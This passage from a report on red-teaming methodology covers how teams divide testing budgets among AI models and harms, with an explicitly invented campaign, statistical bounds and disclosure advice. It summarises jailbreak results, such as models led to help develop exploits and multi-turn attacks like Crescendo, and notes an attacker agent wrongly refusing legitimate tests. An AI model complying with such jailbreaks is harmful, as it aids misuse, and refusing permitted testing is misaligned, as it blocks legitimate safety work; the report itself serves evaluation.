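Such records need careful weighting when failures are rare. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* starts each attack with 5p + 1 imaginary successes and 5(1 − p) + 1 imaginary failures, where p is the attack's past success rate. The extra success does little harm for an attack that works half the time. But a target that failed 0.5% of the time would start with an estimated failure rate of 1.025/7, or about 15%. After 100 attempts with no failure, the estimate would still be about 1%, twice the recorded rate.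 A team that tracks rare failures should leave out the extra success or make it much smaller.

The strength of the prior matters less after a reasonable pilot. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's scheduler predicted failure rates for untested scenarios from features such as whether the task involved a payment, and it counted each prediction as two trials. These predictions raised the severity-weighted total by 5% at a budget of 50 trials and made no clear difference at budgets of 150 or more. Counting each prediction as up to 32 trials gave indistinguishable results at budgets of 100 or more.

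All the campaign results from here on are invented, starting with the pilot.

| Target | Flags | Confirmed findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hacking | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, hacking | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, hacking | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D, hacking | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, leaks | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| B, leaks | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C, leaks | 6 | 4 | 6.0 |
| D, leaks | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A, legal advice | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
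| B, legal advice | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C, legal advice | 8 | 5 | 2.6 |
| D, legal advice | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |

For leaks from model C, the team used 124 units on 100 attempts and six reviews. The estimate is (0.5 + 4) / 2.24, or about 2.0 findings per 100 units, and multiplying by the weight of 3 gives a score of 6.0. Legal advice from C produced more findings but scores lower because those findings have a lower weight.

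The team gives 600 of each adaptive slice to the target with the highest score, 400 to the second and 200 to the third. The first slice goes to leaks from C, legal advice from C and leaks from A, in that order. The scores are noisy because the counts are so small, and fixed shares prevent a target that scores high by chance from getting more than half a slice. The rule is cruder than Thompson sampling, but in the airline trials a simple rule did nearly as well as a more elaborate one.

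For each attempt in the random share, the team picks both the target and the attack method at random, so every target gets about 33 random attempts per round. These attempts keep some testing going on targets that have already received their floor attempts, and they give the team a baseline for its adaptive choices.

### A false alarm and a late breakthrough

In round 1, the judge flags 12 of the hacking attempts on model D. Reviewers read all 12 outputs and see that D discussed the topic in general terms before refusing, so there are no confirmed findings. With the 12 reviews added to its cost, the target scores 0.1. If the team had counted flags as findings, D's hacking score would have risen to about 28, and the target would have received 600 attempts in the next slice.

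The 833 attempts on leaks from C produce 30 flags but only five new findings, because most of the flags are repeats. The score for leaks from C falls from 6.0 to 2.0. The 433 attempts on leaks from A also produce five new findings and, with eight reviews, use 465 units. The new estimate for leaks from A is (0.74 + 5) / 5.65, or about 1.0, and the score is 3.0. The first reallocation therefore raises leaks from A to 600 attempts, cuts leaks from C to 400, and gives legal advice from A 200.

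Model B's hacking target starts round 2 with a score of 0.1, after 433 attempts without a confirmed finding. A tester succeeds on the 610th attempt. By the end of the round, the judge has flagged nine outputs and reviewers have confirmed four distinct findings. The round used 333 attempts and nine reviews, or 369 units, so the estimate is (0.01 + 4) / 4.69, or about 0.86, and the score is 8.6.

The floor made this breakthrough possible. If those attempts had also been allocated by score, the target would have had its 100 pilot attempts and about 67 random ones by then, far short of 610. Equal division would also have worked, by giving every target 900 attempts by the end.

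Before the second reallocation, the team tries the new method 20 times on hacking with each of the other three models. It fails on A and C but works twice on D, and reviewers confirm both successes and count them as one finding. The earlier flags on D were false, but that didn't show D was secure. The 20 attempts and two reviews for D give an estimate of 1 / 1.28 and a score of 7.8. These tests used 60 attempts of the last slice, leaving 1,140. Hacking with B gets 600 of those, hacking with D gets 400, and leaks from A get 140.

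The final round adds three findings on B's hacking target, two on D's and one leak from A.

| Target | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 | Total attempts | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hacking | 0.1 | below 0.1 | 1,120 | 0 |
| B, hacking | 0.1 | 8.6 | 1,700 | 7 |
| C, hacking | 0.1 | below 0.1 | 1,120 | 0 |
| D, hacking | 0.1 | below 0.1, then 7.8 | 1,520 | 3 |
| A, leaks | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1,340 | 11 |
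| B, leaks | 1.1 | 0.8 | 400 | 1 |
| C, leaks | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1,400 | 10 |
| D, leaks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 400 | 0 |
| A, legal advice | 1.4 | 1.0 | 500 | 6 |
| B, legal advice | 0.8 | 0.6 | 300 | 2 |
| C, legal advice | 1.2 | 0.9 | 700 | 11 |
| D, legal advice | 1.0 | 0.7 | 300 | 3 |

The judge flagged 177 outputs over the campaign. Reviewing these, along with the 120 audit reviews, used 297 of the 300 reviews budgeted, so a second false alarm the size of D's would have exceeded the budget.

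### When to reopen a target and when to stop

A method that works on one target is a good reason to reopen similar ones, as the team did with D, and so is an update to the model or its safeguards. A target could easily be replaced midway through a three-month campaign. Anthropic dated its Fable 5.1 card September 1, 2026, and the successor followed on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

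Rerunning old findings is the easiest check after an update, but it isn't enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes rerunning known jailbreaks on the new model and finding no material regressions, but the company's search for new techniques found more jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop exploits. A high-severity target should therefore get a fresh floor after any update that could affect it. In the example that means 1,000 attempts, most of an adaptive slice, so it is worth asking developers to freeze the versions under test. If only the judge has changed, the team can apply the new judge to saved outputs without making new attempts.

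The team should also write down its stopping rule before the pilot, because without one, a team under pressure to approve a launch can stop after a week with no new findings. In the example, the campaign runs until the budget is gone. If two adaptive slices in a row produce no new confirmed finding, the team divides the rest of the adaptive share equally among the high-severity targets. The team never stops testing a target because of a flag, and never takes away a target's floor because it has produced no new findings.

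Fixes for everything the testers reported are also a weak reason to end a campaign. In the testing described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute expects more red-teaming to uncover similar ones. A better stopping rule would require a set amount of new testing effort after the last fix.

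With a fixed set of tests, the scheduler's choices can show when to stop. In Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's replays, once the adaptive schedulers had used up the recorded trials of scenarios that failed at least once, they began using more than a fifth of their trials on scenarios that never failed. After that, further testing increased confidence but led to few discoveries. A red team can always invent another attack, so it may never see such a clear sign to stop.

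### Warning signs during a campaign

Automated testing can easily produce results faster than people can review them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, describes an AI agent that chooses and runs attacks from a plain-language goal. One person used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, a 2025 model, in about three hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. If a third of the results each needed five minutes of human review, the review would take nearly 19 hours. Help Net Security argues that the scarce skill is now telling real risks from scorer errors.

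| Warning sign | What may be wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One target takes the largest share of every slice | The target is weak, or the score is counting repeats | Keep the cap, check for duplicates, and stop rewarding a kind of failure that the team has already documented |
| New findings are paraphrases of old ones | The attacker is repeating a method that worked | Merge them, recalculate the score and change the attack method |
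| Reviews fall behind | Flags are arriving faster than people can read them | Pause adaptive slices, continue the floor, and review high-severity flags first |
| Judge scores rise but reviewers confirm nothing | The judge is misreading this target | Stop allocating by that signal and test the judge on human-labelled outputs |
| A target is silent from the first attempt | The attacks may not be running | Read some transcripts before counting the attempts toward the floor |

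The last sign is easy to miss because the agent's refusals would look the same in a table as failed attacks. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses to set up legitimate tests because the model behind it classifies the goal as harmful. This happens with sensitive topics such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, which many teams would put in the highest tier. To get around this, the Llama Scout test used a more compliant model as both attacker and judge, but if that model misclassifies what is harmful, the same error will affect both roles.

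### When equal effort is the better plan

Comparing targets requires equal effort on each. For an automated hacking evaluation, Anthropic standardised on eight runs per model, partly to make the results reproducible. Time limits for human testers similarly help keep an exercise consistent and fair, although they also restrict how much of the risk it can cover. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that exercises gave testers from 30 minutes to two weeks.

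Equal effort within each tier also makes sense when little of the budget would be left to reallocate. In the example, the floors and confirmation use 7,200 attempts, so a team with a budget of 8,000 would have only 800 left, too few for a scheduler to do much with. Equal effort also makes sense if reviews take a week and the campaign lasts two weeks, because the scheduler would have to rely on unconfirmed flags for most of that time.

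A team can also switch to equal effort partway through. If, after two rounds, the adaptive attempts have produced no more severity-weighted findings per attempt than the random ones, the scores probably aren't helping and the team should divide the remaining attempts equally. A small difference in either direction isn't enough to judge by, because it could be due to chance. If 800 random attempts produce eight findings on average, a particular set of 800 could easily produce four or twelve.

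Even if bad scores made the scheduler useless, it would waste at most a third of the 10,800 attempts in the example, because the other 7,200 belong to the floor or the random share.

### What developers disclose about dividing their effort

Some system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with many new models, now include large figures for red-teaming effort. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports over 700,000 hours of computing, measured in equivalents of the A100 chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports about 200,000 hours for one portion of the automated work. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that Astra received less testing, because it leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its attackers had become more efficient.

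Anthropic reports how much testing each outside tester of Fable 5.1 did. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts, and Gray Swan tested 24 coding scenarios and 200 harmful or borderline queries. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty for the earlier Fable 5 involved about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. The bounty produced no universal jailbreaks, but it did produce two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks.

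The Fable 5.1 card also shows how much a count can change on review. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic concluded that one was permitted work on fixing a vulnerability and that six others produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, testers obtained an exploit only with help from a second, weaker model. Whether those four count as findings depends on the team's definition, and here the developer decided this for its own product.

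Other disclosures give less detail. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the paragraph on outside testing mentions a variety of domains and a focus on catastrophic risk, but not the number of hours or attempts. OpenAI's account of the AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.6 refers to "several rounds" but omits how long they lasted and how the institute divided its time.

None of these accounts of jailbreak testing explains how the testers divided their effort among behaviours, or whether they moved any of it in response to results. The accounts also measure effort in different units, and chip-hours, requests and expert hours can't be added together. Success rates are hard to compare too. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, which covers older models, lists an attack success rate of 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after 100 for Claude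 Opus 4.5, but marks the 100-attempt figure for the OpenAI models as not published.

A reader of these cards therefore can't tell whether a behaviour with no reported jailbreaks received thousands of attempts or only a few. Developers could fill most of this gap with a table like the one for the 12 targets, giving the number of attempts and confirmed findings for each behaviour.

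## What can be claimed about each target afterwards

In the invented campaign, the team had 11 findings of false legal advice from model C and three from model D. But it made 700 attempts on C and 300 on D, so part of the difference comes from testing C more. Dividing by attempts gives 1.6 findings per 100 attempts for C and 1.0 for D. This comparison is fairer, but later attempts on a target tend to produce fewer new findings, so C's 400 extra attempts probably lowered its rate.

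It is better to compare C and D over the same number of attempts. In the first 100 attempts, which every target received in the pilot, C produced five findings and D two. If the two models were equally weak, chance would split seven findings at least that unevenly about 45% of the time, so the pilot doesn't show that C gives worse legal advice than D.

Totals across targets can mislead just as badly. In the earlier example with 200 targets, the adaptive plan was expected to produce about 725 failures from 10,000 attempts, or 7.25%, although the targets' average failure rate was 1.09%. The first figure is higher because most of the attempts went to the weakest targets.

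### What a clean record rules out

Leaks from model D produced no findings in 400 attempts. The rule of three turns such a record into a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. More exactly, the limit is the failure rate p at which n independent attempts would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. With no failures, the upper limit is about 3% after 100 attempts, about 0.75% after 400, and about 0.3% after 1,000. If the number of attempts was fixed, the 3 becomes 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two.

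In practice, three things can raise the limit above 3/n. If the judge catches only 75% of failures, the limit becomes 4/n. A team that reports limits for 12 targets has up to a 46% chance that at least one is wrong, and would need to raise each limit to about 5.5/n to have 95% confidence in all 12 together. If a model answers a given prompt in nearly the same way each time, 1,000 attempts made up of 50 prompts sent 20 times each count as only about 50 independent attempts, so the limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

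The limit for a target with no failures remains valid under adaptive allocation. It can be wrong only if the target went more than 3/p attempts without failing, where p is its true failure rate. The chance of that is at most 5%, regardless of why the team stopped, provided the team counts every attempt from the first.

The limit covers only the kind of attempts the team made. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attack methods against five models, allowing most methods up to 100 calls to the model for each of 200 harmful requests. Against one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, a method called Rainbow Teaming made all 20,000 calls without a success. The rule of three, applied mechanically, would put the failure rate below 0.015% per call. Another method, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 97% of the same requests with about seven calls per request.

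### Why adaptive estimates run low

When a target has failed at least once, the obvious estimate of its failure rate is failures divided by attempts. Adaptive allocation biases this estimate. Suppose a target fails 10% of the time, and the team makes ten attempts, drops the target if it never fails, and otherwise makes 90 more.

| First ten attempts | Chance | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|
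| No failures, so the team drops the target | 35% | 0% |
| At least one failure, so the team makes 90 more attempts | 65% | 10.5% |
| Both cases together | 100% | 6.9% |

The bias arises because the team corrects only one kind of early error. If the target fails three of the first ten attempts, its estimated failure rate is 30%, but 90 more attempts bring the estimate down to about 12%. If it fails none of the first ten, the estimate stays at 0% because the team never makes the attempts that would correct it.

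When better results make an option more likely to be sampled again, sample averages tend to underestimate the true averages. Nie and colleagues proved in 2018 that this happens under a wide range of adaptive rules. A red-teaming scheduler counts a failure as a better result, so its estimated failure rates tend to be too low and the targets look safer than they are.

A different rule can reverse the bias. If the team stops testing each target at its first failure, a target with a 10% failure rate gets an average estimate of about 26%, because it sometimes fails on the first or second attempt and is then recorded as failing 100% or 50% of the time. A reader who doesn't know the stopping rule can't tell whether a published rate is more likely to be too high or too low.

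### Recovering a fair estimate

The simplest remedy is to estimate failure rates only from attempts whose number the team fixed in advance. In the invented campaign, these are the floor and the random share, which total 1,100 attempts on each hacking target, 400 on each leak target and 300 on each legal-advice target. The team still uses the 3,600 adaptive attempts to search for findings but leaves them out of the rates.

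The attacks in this subsample also have to stay the same. After the breakthrough on model B, testers would use the new method in the remaining floor attempts, so B's floor results would combine weaker and stronger attacks. The random share partly avoids this problem because the team also picked the attack method at random, but it contains only 100 attempts per target. A team that needs comparable rates could set aside a fixed list of prompts and run it on every target.

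Another remedy keeps all the data and weights each result by one over the probability that the team would collect it. In the example of the dropped target, the team could continue testing a random quarter of the targets that had no failures in their first ten attempts and count each later failure on those targets four times. The average estimate is then exactly 10%.

Individual estimates become much less stable, though. Targets that the team drops after a clean start still get an estimate of 0%, while those it continues testing get an average of 36%. The weights remove the bias across many targets, but the estimate for any one target remains unreliable, especially when the probability of continuing after a clean start is small. If that probability is zero, no weight can correct the estimate. A team that plans to use weights therefore needs a scheduler that gives every target a known, non-negligible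 chance of more attempts.

### Rankings that change with the budget

The third remedy is to compare results at equal effort. Research on attack methods shows how much effort can affect a comparison. He and colleagues found that, against Llama 3.1 8B, a search method called TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls each, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which randomly changes a prompt and tries again. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. A paper that reported only one budget could make either method look stronger.

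The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking of targets. Best-of-N succeeded more often against both gpt-oss models (92% and 71%) than against GPT-4o (54.5%), while TAP succeeded less often against them (58% and 22.5%) than against GPT-4o (85%). These are all older models, but the reversal would be a problem for any team that ranked its targets using one attack.

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues changed the judging as well as the budget. They first scored each multi-turn attack with its own judge, then counted only successes on which three judges agreed. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The limited budget is the common cap of 10 exchanges mentioned earlier.

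| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo goes from fourth place to first. FITD falls almost entirely because of the change in judging, while either change alone lowers ActorBreaker's result substantially. The last column may understate the real success rates, since three judges who each catch 90% of successes would all agree on only 73% of them if their mistakes were independent. It is still a better basis for a ranking than the first column, where the attacks had different budgets and judges.

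Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that false alarms accumulate when one success in many tries is enough to count as a break, and reports gaps of up to 58 percentage points between two judges on such a measure. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs would mark about 10% of requests as broken after ten attempts each, and about 63% after 100, even if every output was harmless. An adaptive scheduler can therefore make a target look weaker just by testing it more, unless people confirm the flags.

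One way to adjust for effort is to report the budget used per success. *TRACE* (2026) calculates this by dividing the average budget used on each behaviour by the success rate. On He and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B, TAP needed about 18 calls per success and Best-of-N about 29, even though Best-of-N eventually broke more requests. The measure is undefined for a target that never fails, and it depends on the cap, because every request that the attack fails to break uses the whole budget.

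The team's measure of effort also matters. He et al. equalise calls to the target because every attack needs them and anyone can count them, whereas outsiders can't measure the computing that a closed model uses. But ReNeLLM, which needed the fewest calls to the target, made many calls to the model that writes its attacks. Two campaigns with the same number of target calls can therefore cost very different amounts of money.

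He and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate at every budget up to the maximum. A red team could do the same by plotting confirmed findings against effort for each target. Readers could then compare two targets at any level of effort that both received, as long as the attackers were equally well prepared.

### Bounding the wait for an unsafe output

Statisticians have also designed ways to divide a budget unevenly so that the results still support a guarantee. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) study how many responses a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They call this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling and calculate a lower bound on it for each prompt. With a 90% target, the number should be at least as large as the bound for nine out of ten new prompts.

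Such a bound is much lower than the average number of tries. If a prompt produces an unsafe response 1% of the time, independently on each try, the first unsafe response takes 100 tries on average, but the correct 90% lower bound is 11.

Many waits are too long to observe. If a prompt gives 500 safe responses and the team stops, the team knows only that the wait is longer than 500 responses. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Davidov and colleagues adapt survival analysis, which deals with such incomplete records. Their procedure has five steps.

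1. They sample many responses to a set of training prompts and train a model to predict the wait from the text of a prompt.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, they use this model to predict a point by which an unsafe response has, say, a 20% chance of having appeared. They cap this number so that no prompt can use too much of the budget.
3. They decide at random whether to test each calibration prompt up to that point or not at all, using a probability chosen to fit the budget.
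4. They count how often an unsafe response came sooner than a candidate bound, weighting each tested prompt by one over its probability of being tested.
5. They keep the highest bounds for which the weighted share of early failures stays within 10%.

The third step divides the budget. The best probabilities minimize the average weight, because large weights make the estimate unstable. Suppose two prompts have predicted test lengths of 100 and 400 responses, and the budget allows an expected total of 150. The best plan tests the first with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/4, which uses 50 + 100 responses in expectation. The weights are 2 and 4, which average 3. Giving both prompts the same expected number of responses, 75 each, would give weights of about 1.3 and 5.3, which average 3.3.

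The guarantee holds only if new prompts come from the same population as the calibration prompts and the team fixes each prompt's budget before seeing any responses to it. A tester who keeps going because the target model seems about to comply would invalidate it. Responses to the same prompt don't have to be independent, and the prediction model doesn't have to be accurate. An inaccurate model makes the bounds less informative, but they still cover about the right share of prompts. SABER's extrapolation, by contrast, depends on having the right curve.

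In their main test on real prompts, Davidov and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to complete sentences from a collection of 99,442. The model generated about 30 million responses, and an automatic classifier labelled each one as toxic or not. Over five runs, the optimised plan stayed close to the 90% target at every budget, and the bounds rose as the budget grew. A simpler plan that ignored the prompts when dividing the budget gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

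The proven guarantee is weaker than these results. It subtracts an allowance from the 90%:

allowance = √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / m)

where m is the number of calibration prompts, γ is the largest possible weight and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With about 20,000 calibration prompts, as in this test, and δ = 5%, the allowance is about 4 percentage points if every prompt has at least a one-in-two chance of being tested. It rises to about 18 points if some have only a one-in-ten chance. With 200 prompts it would be 44 points even in the first case, so a typical red team couldn't rely on the proof.

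The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts. If one prompt in ten concerned hacking, the bounds could be wrong for every hacking prompt and still meet the 90% target. Davidov and colleagues warn against picking out the prompts with the highest bounds and assuming that 90% of those bounds hold. For the same reason, a red team can't quote a guarantee that covers all its targets together as if it held for one of them.

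### Letting earlier results guide the budget

Davidov and colleagues fix the whole plan before calibration begins. Two of them, Feldman and Romano, then used a method called DAPRO to set dynamic budgets for multi-turn attacks, in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026). A later method from the group, PROBE, lets a budget respond to results without losing the guarantee. Lotan, Feldman and Romano designed it for AI agents that receive tasks one after another (*How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, 2026). PROBE gives an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent will need to complete each task.

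Before each task, PROBE sets a bound and a probability. With that probability, it runs the task up to the bound, and otherwise it skips the task. The probability can depend on everything that happened in earlier tasks, but not on how the current one goes. After the task, PROBE raises future bounds if too many tasks have been exceeding them and lowers them if too few have.

The method has to make this adjustment without results from the tasks it skips. Suppose it runs a task with probability 1/4, and its prediction model gives a 10% chance that the agent exceeds the bound, which counts as a miss. If the method skips the task, it records 0.1 of a miss. If it runs the task, it records −0.3 when the agent finishes within the bound and 3.7 when it doesn't. These values average out to the true chance of a miss even if the predicted 10% is wrong, though a better prediction makes them less noisy.

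Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction-following. PROBE came closer to the 90% target than a simpler weighted method, which set its bounds too high. The proof again holds only on average over the tasks, minus an allowance for uncertainty, and it assumes that the agent's work is checked reliably. Lotan and colleagues suggest using the same approach to predict how long an agent runs before it does something unsafe, but say the result shouldn't be treated as a complete certificate of safety.

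These methods allocate a budget very differently from a scheduler that looks for failures. In the example with two prompts, each has a 20% chance of an unsafe response within its test length, so the plan for valid bounds exposes 0.15 unsafe prompts on average. If the chance is the same on every response, spending all 150 responses on the first prompt would expose 0.28 on average, nearly twice as many, but would reveal nothing about the second. A team that wants both findings and bounds should give each its own share of the budget. The bounds will describe the prompts in the calibration set, so they won't cover attacks invented later.

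### What to disclose for each target

Most of these corrections are possible only if the team publishes enough about how it tested each target. The table lists the minimum to publish, using leaks from model C in the invented campaign as an example.

| What to disclose | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Effort | 1,400 attempts, of which 400 were fixed in advance and 1,000 were adaptive. Total cost $812, including reviews. |
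| Stopping rule | The floor was 300 attempts. Adaptive attempts went to the targets with the highest scores, and testing ended when the budget ran out. |
| Judge error | Reviewers rejected 8 of 46 flags. They also read ten unflagged outputs and found no failures. |
| Findings before deduplication | 38 confirmed failures |
| Findings after deduplication | 10, counting failures as the same if they broke the same policy through the same kind of framing |

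The effort entry should also name the model version and the attack methods, because any upper limit applies only to those. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* gives the example of an attack that searches for 500 steps and one that rewrites the prompt once, which a table of success rates would list side by side without showing the difference. If the scheduler chose targets at random with known probabilities, the team should also publish them so that others can calculate the weights.

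The 38 failures in 1,400 attempts suggest how often an attacker using these methods would succeed, although adaptive allocation biases this estimate. The 10 distinct findings indicate how many separate problems the developer has to fix.

The judge-error entry is the weakest part of the example. Ten clean outputs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% among the outputs the judge didn't flag. This matters most for a target with no findings, such as leaks from model D. The limit of 0.75% for that target assumes the judge catches every leak, which an audit of ten outputs can't support. The team should either measure the judge's recall on known leaks from D or report only that 400 attempts produced no confirmed findings.
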